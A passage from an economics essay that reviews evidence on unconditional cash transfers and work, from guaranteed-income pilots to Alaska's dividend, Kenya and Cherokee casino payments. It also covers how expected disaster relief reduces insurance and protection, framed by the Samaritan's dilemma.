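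WU Vienna reports that the German recipients saved more than a third of the money, and that they saved more than twice as much as the comparison group. If they treated that third as money for later, a permanent grant of the same size might have affected their hours about one and a half times as much. They were single and steadily employed, with no household to support, which may explain why they could save and most of the Americans didn't.

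*Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) found that the Germans' mental health was still better 18 months after the payments ended. In the American trial, similar gains faded after the first year.

In a 2017–18 experiment, Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of a benefit of similar size, and let them keep the money if they found a job. Bernhard and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Jouko Verho and colleagues that found no effect on employment, although removing the penalty for working should have raised it. Many participants may have had few job offers, in which case a better reward for working couldn't have made much difference.

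### Payments that shrink as earnings rise

Unlike cash with no conditions, the payments in the negative income tax experiments shrank as recipients earned more. A negative income tax guarantees a minimum income and reduces the payment by less than a dollar for each dollar earned, for example by 50 cents.

Five such experiments took place in North America between 1968 and 1975, four of them in the United States. They involved about 8,700 people and were among the first large randomised trials in social science. University of Chicago Urban Labs reports that the results pointed to small falls in work, but that the fall was statistically significant in only one experiment.

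Theory predicts larger falls in work than under a flat grant, because the payments made people richer and also reduced the reward for working. The experiments don't reliably measure the difference, because they relied mainly on self-reports and dropout rates differed between the groups being compared. In Seattle and Denver, participants misreported their income or hours, and they had an incentive to, because lower reported earnings brought a larger payment. Recipients of a flat grant gain nothing by hiding their earnings from whoever pays it. Such misreporting is also a form of moral hazard, and it would make the fall in work look larger than it was.

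### Two readings of the American pilots

Dozens of American cities and charities have tried guaranteed income since 2017, and two reviews published in 2026 reach very different conclusions about work. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wrote *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. They counted 122 pilots, which paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 were randomised trials with published results on employment. Those 30 raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but the four with more than 500 recipients lowered it by an average of 3.2 points.

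Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) covers more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes with relevant findings. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and paid for some of the early pilots.

Small samples explain part of the disagreement. Half of the 30 randomised pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. In a pilot with 150 recipients and 175 controls, about half of them employed, chance commonly moves the result by five or six percentage points in either direction. If the payments really lowered employment by four points, about one such pilot in four would still show a rise. The published results range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, and much of that spread is probably noise.

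A simple average gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000. Weighting the 30 results by the number of recipients turns the rise of 0.8 points into a fall of about 0.4 points. One pilot in Denver, which focused on housing stability, reported the rise of 20 points. The simple average of the other 29 results is only about 0.1 points. Neither calculation supports a claim that cash generally raises employment.

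The four largest pilots also differ from one another, as figures from Corinth and Mayhew show.

| Pilot | Recipients | Total paid to each | Change in share employed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $12,000 | −4 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $2,700 | +0.2 |
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 | $36,000 | −4.1 |
| Compton, California | 695 | $12,000 | −5 |

Chelsea, the only pilot without a fall, paid each recipient much less than the others did. University of Chicago Urban Labs says the Compton pilot had no overall effect on participation, presumably because the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But employment fell by 13 percentage points among people who had worked part-time before the pilot. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55% of its original sample and relied on surveys alone. The case for a fall of three or four points therefore depends heavily on the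 results from Texas and Illinois.

Dropout is a more serious problem than chance because it can bias results in one direction. In the 26 randomised pilots that allow a calculation, an average of 37% of participants dropped out. Suppose 50 of 100 recipients have jobs, and 40 of those 50 answer the final survey but only 30 of the other 50 do. Employment among respondents will be 57%. If half the control group also works and its dropout is unrelated to work, the pilot will appear to have raised employment by seven points when it had no effect. The pilot in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reportedly raised employment by 17 points, but half of its participants had dropped out within six months, according to The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*. Dropout could equally hide a rise, and the published figures don't show which way it skewed the results.

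The choice of evidence explains most of the remaining disagreement. Economic Security Project combines randomised trials with participants' own accounts and before-and-after figures. It reports, for example, that employment rose from 37% to 66% during a pilot in Seattle and from 49% to 63% around one in Saint Paul. Neither figure has a comparison group, which matters because people often join such programmes at a low point and would have recovered anyway, and because many pilots began as the job market was recovering from the pandemic.

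The Texas and Illinois trial shows why a control group matters. In its surveys, the share of recipients with jobs rose from 58% before the payments to about 72% during them, while the control group's share rose from 59% to 74%. By these surveys, the payments reduced employment by about two points, but a before-and-after comparison of recipients alone would have suggested a gain of 14 points.

Results also depend on how studies define employment. The Economic Security Project reports that full-time work rose ten percentage points among participants in a pilot in Ithaca, New York, while Corinth and Mayhew list no effect on employment of any kind. Both could be right if people moved from part-time to full-time jobs, but with only 110 recipients, both results are weak evidence.

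Economic Security Project also argues that people who work less usually spend the time on their families, often by dropping a second job. It cites a trial in Texas and Illinois in which single parents were 18% less likely to hold two jobs, but doesn't mention that overall employment fell in that trial. Across all recipients, the jobs people left were mostly their main ones, and leisure increased more than any other use of time. It also cites stronger evidence from Arlington, Virginia, where recipients' median earnings rose by 36%, compared with 9% in the control group.

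Corinth and Mayhew's reading of the larger trials is the more convincing. A payment of around $1,000 a month probably lowers employment by a few percentage points among Americans on low incomes. It may still help some groups find work, but the small pilots can't reliably show which ones.

### A twelve-year promise in Kenya

All the American and German payments stopped within a few years, and recipients knew it. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has tested a much longer promise in rural Kenya. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly divided 295 villages into four groups:

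- In 44 villages, every adult was to get about $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for the most basic needs.
- In 80 villages, adults got the same amount for two years.
- In 71 villages, adults got about $500 at the start, worth roughly as much as the two years of payments.
- The remaining 100 villages got nothing.

The researchers surveyed the villages after about two years. By then adults in all three paid groups had received similar amounts, but only those in the 44 villages expected ten more years of payments. Comparing them with the two-year group nearly isolates the effect of that promise.

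The promise did not make people work less. Households in the 12-year villages spent fewer hours working on other people's farms and slightly more on their own businesses, so their total work didn't change. The same was true in the two-year villages. The number of businesses outside farming rose by a quarter in the 12-year villages, and the combined net revenue of these businesses nearly doubled. The two-year payments had smaller effects on business, though some of the differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

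People with the long promise were also much more likely to join savings clubs, in which members pay into a common pot and take turns collecting it. This runs against the worry that a secure income removes the reason to save. Banerjee and colleagues explain it with a simple model. Opening a shop takes a lump sum that most households don't have and can't borrow. Someone with two years of payments may not have saved enough until the payments are about to end, but someone with 12 years can save, open the shop and keep investing in it.

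That explanation also limits what the result implies for rich countries. In the baseline survey, 85% of households had gone hungry at least once in the previous year, and only 13% had a bank account. A little capital can make work pay much better in such a place. The delivery driver already has savings and a full-time job, so the same promise might let her work less. The findings also cover only the first two of 12 years of payments, so they don't show how recipients behave as the last payments approach.

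### What temporary payments to a few people cannot show

Landry (2024), writing on behalf of an institute that favours guaranteed income, warns in *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report* against treating pilots like drug trials, in which success in a small group justifies giving the treatment to everyone.

People may respond differently to a permanent income than to a temporary one. A recipient who leaves a good job for three years of payments will need another job in the fourth, so a short trial may understate how many people would stop working. Over a longer period, people might train for different careers, or not train at all. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American lottery winners, who earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. Many had won large sums, and they may not resemble the people in the pilots, but the figure is a reason not to treat 16 cents as an upper limit.

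A pilot with a thousand people scattered across two states can't change wages or prices. If a whole country worked less, employers would have to pay more, which would draw some people back. Wages did rise in the Kenyan villages, and workers from outside appear to have filled the gaps, but a whole country has no neighbouring villages to draw on. People may also care how many of their neighbours have stopped working, and a pilot doesn't change the neighbours' habits.

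The money in these trials came from donors or from budgets that recipients' taxes barely affected, and no pilot raised taxes on its participants to fund the grants. In the driver's example, a 30% wage tax added about two-fifths to the fall in hours caused by the grant. A trial without such a tax doesn't measure that additional fall. Leaving out the tax would matter less if profits from AI paid for the guarantee.

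The payments were also modest, averaging $616 a month across the American pilots, which is too little to live on, let alone the "high income" that Musk has promised. In the four largest pilots, a 10% rise in household income lowered employment by about 1.8% on average. Applying that ratio to a grant that doubled or tripled someone's income would be guesswork. Corinth and Mayhew add that the pilots ran during or soon after the pandemic, and that people might respond quite differently once AI has transformed the job market.

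Above all, none of the flat-grant trials tested the Samaritan's dilemma. The organisers fixed the payment in advance and did not raise it for anyone who quit a job, spent the money or took on too much debt. A national government would have to decide every year whether to give such people more help, and that decision could matter more to the driver than the size of her grant.

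## Permanent payments, social norms and the next generation

If everyone on the delivery driver's street is guaranteed the same income for life, several neighbours may quit their jobs before she does, and she may feel less awkward about joining them. Her children would then grow up among more adults without jobs. Economists have a theory of how such habits could spread, and a few places have paid their residents for long enough to test parts of it.

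### How a work norm can collapse

In *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999) assume a norm that people should live off their own work. Each person in their model either works or lives on a government transfer. Living on the transfer carries a stigma that weakens as more people do it, so each person who stops working makes it slightly easier for the next person to stop.

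Suppose 100 people can each get a transfer of $20,000 a year if they don't work. Ten of them could take home $8,000 from a job, 60 could take home $20,000, and 30 could take home $40,000. Everyone values the extra free time at $10,000. The stigma of being on the transfer feels like losing $200 for each of the 100 who is not on it. Life on the transfer is worth $30,000 minus the stigma.

| People on the transfer | Stigma | Worth of life on the transfer | Who prefers it to working |
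|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $18,000 | $12,000 | The 10 lowest earners |
| 50 | $10,000 | $20,000 | The 10 lowest earners, with the middle 60 undecided |
| 70 | $6,000 | $24,000 | The 10 lowest earners and the middle 60 |

If 10 people are on the transfer, nobody else wants to join them, but if 70 are on it, none of them wants to go back to work. The policy and the people are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on past events. If 45 of the middle group lose their jobs in a recession, 55 people are on the transfer and life on it is worth $21,000. The other 15 in the middle group then quit, and the 45 don't go back to work when jobs become available again. In *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 2003), norms adjust with a delay, and a temporary rise in unemployment can cause a lasting increase in the number of people on benefits. A few years of job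 losses caused by AI could have the same effect, even if new jobs appeared later.

The tax burden normally limits this process. Supporting ten recipients costs $200,000 a year, but supporting 70 costs $1.4 million, or nearly $47,000 for each of the 30 people still working. Voters who see that generous benefits weaken the norm will choose less generous ones, as the 2003 paper shows. If AI profits paid the $1.4 million, the low-work outcome would be affordable and voters would have less reason to avoid it.

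A flat grant changes the example greatly because people who work get it too. The only gain from not working is free time, minus the stigma. Even with 70 people out of work, that gain is worth $4,000, less than the lowest wage, so everyone goes back to work. The low-work outcome returns only if the grant makes people value their free time at more than $26,000. The danger under a flat grant therefore depends mainly on how strong the income effect is when payments are permanent.

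### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's oil fund has paid nearly all residents, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022) studied its effects up to 2014 in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*. Over roughly that period, the dividend ranged from $331 to about $2,000 a person. Households received an average of about $4,000 a year, in 2010 prices, and total payments equalled about 7% of the state's labour income.

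Because everyone got the dividend, no Alaskans could serve as a comparison group. Jones and Marinescu combined several other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, in proportions that matched Alaska's employment before 1982. Afterwards, employment in Alaska was 0.1 percentage points higher than in this "synthetic Alaska", with a 95% range from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. Part-time work rose by 1.8 points, or 17%, and this seems to have been mainly among married women. The gap in part-time work widened over the decades. A slowly weakening norm would produce that pattern, but so would any other gradual change that affected Alaska and not the comparison states.

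Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend discouraged some work but that recipients' spending created jobs. They calculate from other studies that the income effect should have lowered employment by 1.7 points and the spending should have raised it by 1.0. The margin of error in the Alaskan data includes a fall of 1.7 points, with no offset from spending. The results rule out a collapse in work over three decades, but not the modest fall expected from a payment of this size.

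The spending offset may also be weaker in an economy run largely by AI. It works because Alaskans spend part of their dividends on services from other Alaskans, such as restaurant meals and haircuts. If AI supplied most of what recipients bought, their spending would create fewer jobs for people.

### Lottery winners

The predicted fall of 1.7 points comes from a study of Swedish lottery winners by David Cesarini and colleagues. Lottery winners are useful to researchers because chance decides who wins and the money is theirs permanently. Jones and Marinescu report that a $140,000 prize reduced employment by two points. That prize is worth about $4,650 a year for life by the method they use to value the Alaskan dividend, which is far too little to live on. Nine in ten winners received $1,400 or less, so the estimate relies heavily on the few who won large sums.

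Jones and Marinescu pool several lottery studies and the negative income tax experiments, and conclude that 10% more unearned income reduces earnings by about 1%. The American lottery winners whom Corinth and Mayhew cite seem to have responded much more strongly, earning 52 cents less for each extra dollar. Part of that gap may come from how researchers convert a prize into yearly income. Suppose someone wins $140,000 and then earns $1,500 less each year. Her earnings fall by about 11 cents per dollar of yearly prize income if researchers spread the prize over ten years, but by 32 cents if they spread it over her whole life.

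Either figure could underestimate the effect of a universal guarantee. A lottery winner who quits still lives among people who work, so lottery studies measure the income effect while the norm of working stays largely unchanged.

### Iran's national payments

Iran came closer than Alaska to paying its whole population a substantial share of their income. In 2011 the government began monthly payments covering more than 70 million people. *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) puts them at 28% of median household income per person. That was only about $1.50 a day per person, according to Business Insider's *Iran tried its own basic income scheme*.

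The payments compensated people for the sudden loss of subsidies on goods such as fuel and bread. Households were therefore less than 28% better off, and the income effect should have been smaller than that figure suggests. To estimate the effect on work, the two economists used the fact that some households joined later than others and that the same payment mattered more to poorer ones. They found no evidence that people worked less, except among young people with weak ties to the labour market. Workers in services seem to have increased their hours, perhaps because some used the money to expand their businesses.

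That exception matters for the theory of norms, since people who have never had a steady job may be the first to find that they can do without one. But the study covers only a short period under normal conditions. The researchers explain in an article for the International Growth Centre that the United States tightened sanctions in 2012, less than a year after the payments began, and demand for labour in Iran fell.

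### Children who grew up with a dividend

In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began sharing part of the profits equally among its members, whether or not they worked. Researchers were already following 1,420 children in the area, about 350 of them American Indian. They could compare children in families that received the payments with neighbours who got nothing, both before and after the payments began. They could also compare the youngest American Indian children, who spent six years at home with the extra money before turning 18, with the oldest, who had two.

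*How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the payments added about $3,500 a year to household incomes that had averaged $22,781, a rise of 15%. Parents did not work less. Their children became more agreeable and more conscientious, and those with the worst initial scores improved most. Conscientiousness includes being responsible and hardworking, so one would expect it to fall if a dividend taught children that effort was pointless.

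An earlier paper, *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008), found that four more years of payments gave children from poor households about one more year of schooling by age 21. Children from households that had never been poor showed no clear gain. Unlike a flat grant, the scheme also gave young members an incentive to finish high school, because those who did received their own payments at 18 and the rest had to wait until 21.

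The benefits seem to have lasted. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, interviewed the children again at 25 and 30. Those whose families had received payments reported fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression than their neighbours and were doing better financially, after adjusting for differences in childhood. The tribe had also used casino money to improve local services, which may account for some of the difference.

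Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, studied the next generation's third-grade test scores. An extra ten years of payments during a mother's childhood was associated with scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than other trends would predict. Scores were falling steeply among other children in the area, while the American Indian children's scores held up better but did not rise.

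All these results come from one tribe. *Tribal Casinos, Economic Wellbeing, and Intergenerational Mobility*, by Akee, Jones and Simeonova, used tax records to study about 102,000 American Indian adults from many tribes who lived on or beside reservations in 1989. Cash payments lowered their formal employment by 1.8 percentage points, give or take 1.3. American Indians living elsewhere showed no clear change. This estimate may understate the effect on people who received money, because the researchers could see where a tribe paid dividends but not who got them.

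The children of those adults had adult incomes about 23% higher where tribes paid dividends than where tribes only ran casinos. This doesn't show that they earned more from work, because taxable income can include the dividends. The estimated effect of the cash on whether they worked was close to zero, but the margin of error was more than seven percentage points either way.

Akee and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that the children of Swedish lottery winners did not gain in health, schooling or skills, and that Sweden already gives poor children better access to health care and schooling than the United States does. A guarantee may therefore help children who are poor now the most, and do much less for the driver's children, whose household already has a full-time wage.

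### What parents pass on

Parents also face a Samaritan's dilemma. In *Raising Children to Work Hard*, Lindbeck and Nyberg consider parents who would never let a grown child go without, and so cannot credibly threaten to withdraw support. They can instead teach the child early on that living off others is shameful. If the government will support the child anyway, the parents have less reason to do this, and Lindbeck and Nyberg report evidence that generous social insurance does weaken their motive. The effect of generous benefits on work would then appear only when those children grew up, and even Alaska's three decades of data cover little more than one generation.

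The clearest evidence that benefit use passes from parent to child comes from Norway. Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad (2014), in *Family Welfare Cultures*, studied parents who appealed after officials refused them disability insurance. Appeals went to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so luck partly decided which parents got the benefit. When a parent won, their adult child became 6 percentage points more likely to claim disability insurance within five years, and 12 points more likely within ten.

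In *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2016), David Price and Jae Song found no such inheritance among families from the negative income tax experiment in Seattle and Denver. They used government records to trace the families four decades later. The families had received thousands of dollars a year in extra benefits for three or five years in the 1970s. After the payments ended, the adults earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group. Most of the difference arose between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests earlier retirement. The adults were also more likely to apply for disability benefits. Their children's earnings and use of disability benefits did not differ significantly from those of children in the control group.

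The Norwegian result may reflect children learning how the system works more than a taste for idleness. A child who watches a parent win an appeal learns that the benefit exists, how to apply and that respectable people receive it. Parents have much less to teach their children about a flat grant, which people don't have to qualify for and don't lose by taking a job, than about an income floor or a disability scheme. The Seattle and Denver results complicate this explanation, because payments there shrank as earnings rose and the children still showed no effect. But those payments lasted only a few years, while a Norwegian disability claim can last until retirement.

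### Oil states

The Gulf monarchies have provided for their citizens out of oil and gas revenue for decades. In Kuwait and Qatar, most citizens who have jobs work for the government, and foreigners do most of the work in private firms. This doesn't by itself show that rich people whose state provides for them won't do ordinary jobs.

But these states distribute much of the money as salaries. Suppose the driver lived in one of them and was offered a secure government post with light duties at $50,000, while her present job paid $40,000. She would take the post even if she had no wish to work less, and she might see little point in the course in electrical work. If the state instead paid her $20,000 whatever she did and offered no post, she could keep her job and have $60,000. The government post makes her richer, but it also discourages private work as a claw-back does, because she has to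 give up her private salary to take it.

Another difference is that a government funded by oil doesn't need its citizens' taxes, so they have less influence over it, and it can hand out jobs to keep them loyal. Overstaffed ministries may therefore reflect rulers' desire for loyalty as much as the effect of a secure income on people. Alaska and Norway have oil money and elected governments but don't promise everyone a public job, and work hasn't collapsed in either place. This suggests that the jobs and the politics matter a good deal, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of income, because Alaska's dividend is small and Norway spends its oil wealth on public services rather than cheques.

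### The missing combination

None of these well-documented cases is universal, permanent and generous at once.

| Case | Does everyone get it? | Is it permanent? | Is it enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Nearly all residents | Yes, though the amount varies | No |
| Eastern Cherokee | All members of one tribe | Members expected it to be | No, about 15% of earlier income in the first years |
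| Iran | Nearly the whole country | It had no fixed end | No, 28% of median income |
| Lottery prizes | No | Yes, if the winner saves the money | Only the largest prizes |
| Gulf states | Citizens, but not most foreign workers | While the revenue lasts | Often, but largely through public jobs |

Adding up the effects of smaller payments may not predict the effect of the full combination. In the example with 100 people, the middle group still prefers to work even if the number on the transfer rises from 10 to 49, but if a few more people leave work, all 60 members of the group stop. A researcher who saw only the rise to 49 would conclude that the norm would hold.

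A few American Indian tribes may already have something close to the missing case. Akee, Jones and Simeonova report that casino dividends range from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands. A tribe at the top of that range would be paying all its members a permanent income they could live on. Because tribes keep the amounts secret, the researchers could not compare the most generous tribes with the rest, only tribes that paid dividends with tribes that did not.

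## Disaster relief and the decision to insure

Unlike the dividends in Alaska and among the Eastern Cherokee, relief after a flood, a wildfire or a failed harvest can increase when someone has been careless, because it depends on how much people lose and often on whether they had insurance. Economists call it charity hazard when people buy less insurance or protection because they expect relief after a disaster. Expecting help can also affect where people live.

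### Building on the flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates time inconsistency with a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there. But once houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees, and people build because they know it will.

Suppose a house by the river is worth $20,000 more to its owner than the same house inland, but floods will do $50,000 of damage to it over the years. A levee that prevents the damage costs $3 million. If people expect no levee, nobody builds there. If 100 households build anyway, they face $5 million of damage, and the government sensibly spends $3 million to prevent it. Each household gains $20,000, but taxpayers spend $30,000 per house, so the country is $10,000 worse off for each one.

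A levee is worth its cost only if it protects at least 60 houses, so a household will build a house there only if it expects enough others to do the same. When enough people take the same risk, they can count on help that none of them would get individually.

In Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, the government knows what its actions will do and considers the whole future each time it decides. But it decides whether to build a levee after the houses are already there, so it has no reason to consider how the prospect of a levee affected the people who built them. A highly capable AI that chose the best action at each moment would have the same problem, however well it calculated. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the flood plain would prevent the problem.

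Firefighting in the American West has a similar effect. Baylis and Boomhower (2023), in *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States*, used government records to estimate how much more agencies spend on a fire when homes are nearby. From this they calculated the present value of the expected future cost of protecting each home, which can exceed 20% of the home's value, or $80,000 for a $400,000 house. The subsidy is largest where the fire hazard is high and the houses are far apart, presumably because a crew does much the same work to defend one house as several close together.

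Federal agencies spent about $43 billion on fighting wildfires from 1985 to 2017, according to NBER's *Building in Wildland-Urban Interface Areas Boosts Wildfire Costs* (2020). Neither home buyers nor the local authorities that permit building take this cost into account. Even buyers who never think about firefighters may choose a riskier place than they would if they had to pay for the protection. The size of the subsidy indicates how strong the incentive is, but not how many of the houses would otherwise have been built somewhere safer.

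Jakarta may soon repeat the flood-plain example on a much larger scale. The city floods often and increasingly badly, and the Indonesian government has proposed a giant sea wall. Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, modelled developers and residents who consider flood risk when they decide where to build and live. In the model, the expectation of government protection keeps people on the coast and limits migration inland, even in the long run. Incentives to move inland reduce the problem. These results depend on how well the model captures people's expectations over several decades.

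The wall may not be a lasting solution either. *The giant sea wall project* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, reports that people are worried about who will pay for the wall's long-term maintenance. It adds that such defences are often only a stopgap, because the sea is rising while the land sinks. If people keep building on the coast in the meantime, a future government will have more to protect.

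### One household's choice

Relief can also change whether people insure the houses they already have. Suppose a household has a 10% chance of losing 100 in a flood, so full insurance at a fair price costs 10. If the government would cover 60 of an uninsured loss and nothing of an insured one, the household can expect an average payment of 10 if it insures and 6 if it doesn't. Insurance therefore costs 10 but adds only 4 in expected payments.

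A cautious household may still buy insurance. Without it, the household has a one-in-ten chance of losing 40, and it may be willing to pay 6 more than it expects to get back to avoid that risk. It may also doubt that the relief will come. The table assumes that the household judges its position by ln(wealth), as in the earlier saving example. The third column gives the certain amount of wealth that the household would find as good as going uninsured. With insurance, the household has 140 whether or not a disaster happens.

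| Relief for an uninsured loss | What insurance adds to expected payments | Value of going uninsured | Does it insure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 134.4 | Yes |
| 60, with a 50% chance | 7 | 139.8 | Yes, but only just |
| 60, for certain | 4 | 145.4 | No |

A much more cautious household would insure even in the last case, and so might one that couldn't raise 40 in cash because all its wealth was in the house.

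Guaranteed relief costs the government 6 on average. As with saving, the household would be better off receiving that 6 in advance as a grant, because it could then insure and have 146 whatever happened. But it would insure only if it believed that no relief would follow.

The evidence broadly supports the table. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (2019), a laboratory study, found that people wanted less flood insurance when government compensation was either possible or certain. Other researchers surveyed 220 flood victims in Austria, which has a standing relief fund, and Germany, which has tended to decide on relief after each flood. According to Andor and colleagues, that survey found a stronger charity hazard where relief was more institutionalised. A guarantee that people trusted completely might therefore reduce insurance more than today's unreliable relief does.

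### Flood insurance in the United States

Charity hazard is hard to measure because places that flood often receive more relief and also have more reason to insure, so a simple comparison can make relief appear to encourage insurance. Andor and colleagues list nine earlier sets of results on floods and storms. Relief was associated with less insurance or protection in four of them, with more in three, and with no clear difference in two.

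*Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) combined American records of flood insurance and federal disaster aid from 2000 to 2011. To separate the effect of aid from that of flood risk, the study needed differences in aid that were unrelated to risk. An earlier version, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013), used differences that came from politics, because presidents have been more generous with aid in election years and in closely contested places.

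In the later study, grants to households reduced the average amount of cover by $4,000 to $5,000 in the following year. That was only about 3% of the average cover, but it was more than the average flood grant of $2,984. The share of households with insurance didn't fall. Kousky and colleagues think this is because people who accept a grant have to buy a policy, so they can reduce only its size. Low-interest government loans had no consistent effect, which makes sense because borrowers still pay for most of the damage themselves.

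The rule that aid recipients must buy insurance may also explain some results that seem to contradict charity hazard. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US*, a study of 1,158 counties from 2016 to 2020, found that the number of flood policies rose 5.2% in the year after federal payouts. But *Disasters as learning experiences or disasters as policy opportunities* attributes most new policies after hurricanes to the rule. It estimates that a hurricane raises flood insurance purchases by 7.2%, but voluntary purchases by only 1.5%.

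Aid to local governments for clearing debris and repairing infrastructure doesn't require households to buy flood insurance, and Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that it lowers the share of a county's households that are insured. Some of that fall may be sensible, since better drains and roads can reduce the damage from the next flood.

American disaster relief has little effect on insurance cover partly because the grants are small. The 2013 version, which covered only Florida, found that cover fell by nearly $18,700 in areas with the largest average grants and rose by more than $20,500 in areas with the smallest. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people who receive small grants learn how little help they will get. These are early results from one state, but they are a reason not to assume that cover would also fall by only 3% if a wealthy provider rebuilt every house in full.

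### Which precautions Germans give up

*Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* (Andor, Osberghaus and Simora, 2020) compares insurance with physical protection. A 2017 version of the paper describes about 6,100 survey responses from German homeowners in 2012 and 2014. The homeowners reported whether they had flood insurance, whom they expected to help them financially after a flood, and whether they had taken any of six precautions, such as fitting valves that stop sewage flowing back into the house.

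In areas at risk of flooding, owners who expected help from the government or charities were about nine percentage points less likely to have insurance. Elsewhere there was no reliable difference. But across the whole sample, owners who expected help were nearly five percentage points more likely to have taken physical precautions.

The terms of German relief may explain this contrast. The government has often helped only people without insurance, so buying a policy can mean giving up relief. Installing a valve in the drain doesn't disqualify anyone from relief, and it prevents damage that money can't fully compensate for. If this explanation is right, people skip insurance because it could disqualify them from relief, but still take other precautions.

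The finding about insurance is less certain than the total number of responses suggests. Only 7.5% of the homeowners lived in areas at risk, and fewer than a third of all owners expected help, so the result depends on perhaps 140 responses. The study also can't establish that expecting relief caused people to go without insurance, because people who decide against insurance for other reasons may persuade themselves that the government will help.

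### Farmers who choose less cover

American farmers can choose how much of their expected harvest to insure. A plan with 50% cover pays out only if the harvest is worth less than half its expected value, while one with 85% cover pays out if it is worth less than 85%. The government pays about two-thirds of the premiums. Congress also made disaster payments every year from 1990 to 2010, averaging $1.8 billion a year. Insured farmers could usually receive both, as long as the total didn't bring them above 95% of what the crop would have been worth.

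Suppose a crop would normally be worth 100 and drought reduces it to 40. A farmer with 85% cover gets 45 from the insurer, which leaves room for at most 10 in disaster aid. With 50% cover, the farmer gets 10 from the insurer and could receive up to 45 in aid. Going without insurance gains the farmer little, because the cheapest plans are almost free and the aid may not come. A farmer who expects aid therefore has reason to keep a policy but choose a cheaper one.

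In *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*, Deryugina and Kirwan (2018) found that farmers spent less on insurance when they could expect more disaster aid. To isolate the effect of aid, they used the share of each county's votes that went to third-party presidential candidates. Counties with more of these voters received more aid, because politicians can hope to win them over and aid to farmers is popular with people who don't farm. When farmers could expect 10% more aid, they spent 2% less on premiums. They didn't insure less land, but the number of policies with 80% to 90% cover fell by about 12%, and the number of less generous policies rose. A direct comparison of aid and insurance in the same data, without using the political differences, shows slightly more insurance where there was more aid.

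This method could mislead if hard times on farms led both to protest votes and to cheaper insurance. Deryugina and Kirwan control for farm income and get similar results when they exclude counties with many agricultural workers, so hard times probably aren't the main explanation.

They also found that farmers who expected 10% more aid spent less on labour and fertiliser, and their crop revenue fell by 3.5%. The revenue figure is harder to believe because the value of the harvest per acre fell by only 0.3% and the insured area didn't shrink, so it isn't clear where the rest of the lost revenue came from. The evidence that farmers bought cheaper insurance is more convincing than the evidence that they farmed much less.

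*Crop insurance implications of permanently authorizing the Emergency Relief Program*, a later simulation of corn and soybean farmers, found that making the programme permanent would have very modest effects on insurance. The simulated farmers choose cover based on how it would affect their future wealth, whereas Deryugina and Kirwan studied real choices under earlier programmes. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that relief's effect on insurance depends heavily on how the programme calculates payments.

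Congress tried more than once to stop making disaster payments to farmers. In 1980 it replaced a standing disaster programme with expanded subsidised insurance, but by 1988 it had still spent $6.9 billion on disaster payments, compared with $4.3 billion in insurance payouts. In 1994 it required many farmers to hold basic insurance and put disaster payments under ordinary spending limits. A congressman declared that emergency spending on agricultural disasters was over. Congress dropped the insurance requirement after a year and in 1998 went back to treating disaster payments as emergency spending.

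### Governments that expect foreign aid

Poor countries may also neglect disaster protection because they expect richer ones to help. Hurricane Mitch killed about 5,600 people in Honduras in 1998, and development aid to the country rose from $361 million in 1997 to $1.7 billion in 1999. Honduras needed the help, but a government that expects such a response has less reason to spend its own money on shelters and warning systems.

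*Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma* (Raschky and Schwindt, 2016) examined 5,089 disasters in 81 developing countries from 1979 to 2012. It concluded that past foreign aid discourages governments from protecting their people, especially in poorer countries with weaker political institutions. An earlier version, *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (2009), had less consistent results. Countries that had received more aid suffered more deaths from storms, but aid had no clear effect on deaths from floods or earthquakes. Government neglect may make more difference in storms because governments can save many lives just by passing on a forecast, whereas most people in poor countries can't afford earthquake-resistant buildings.

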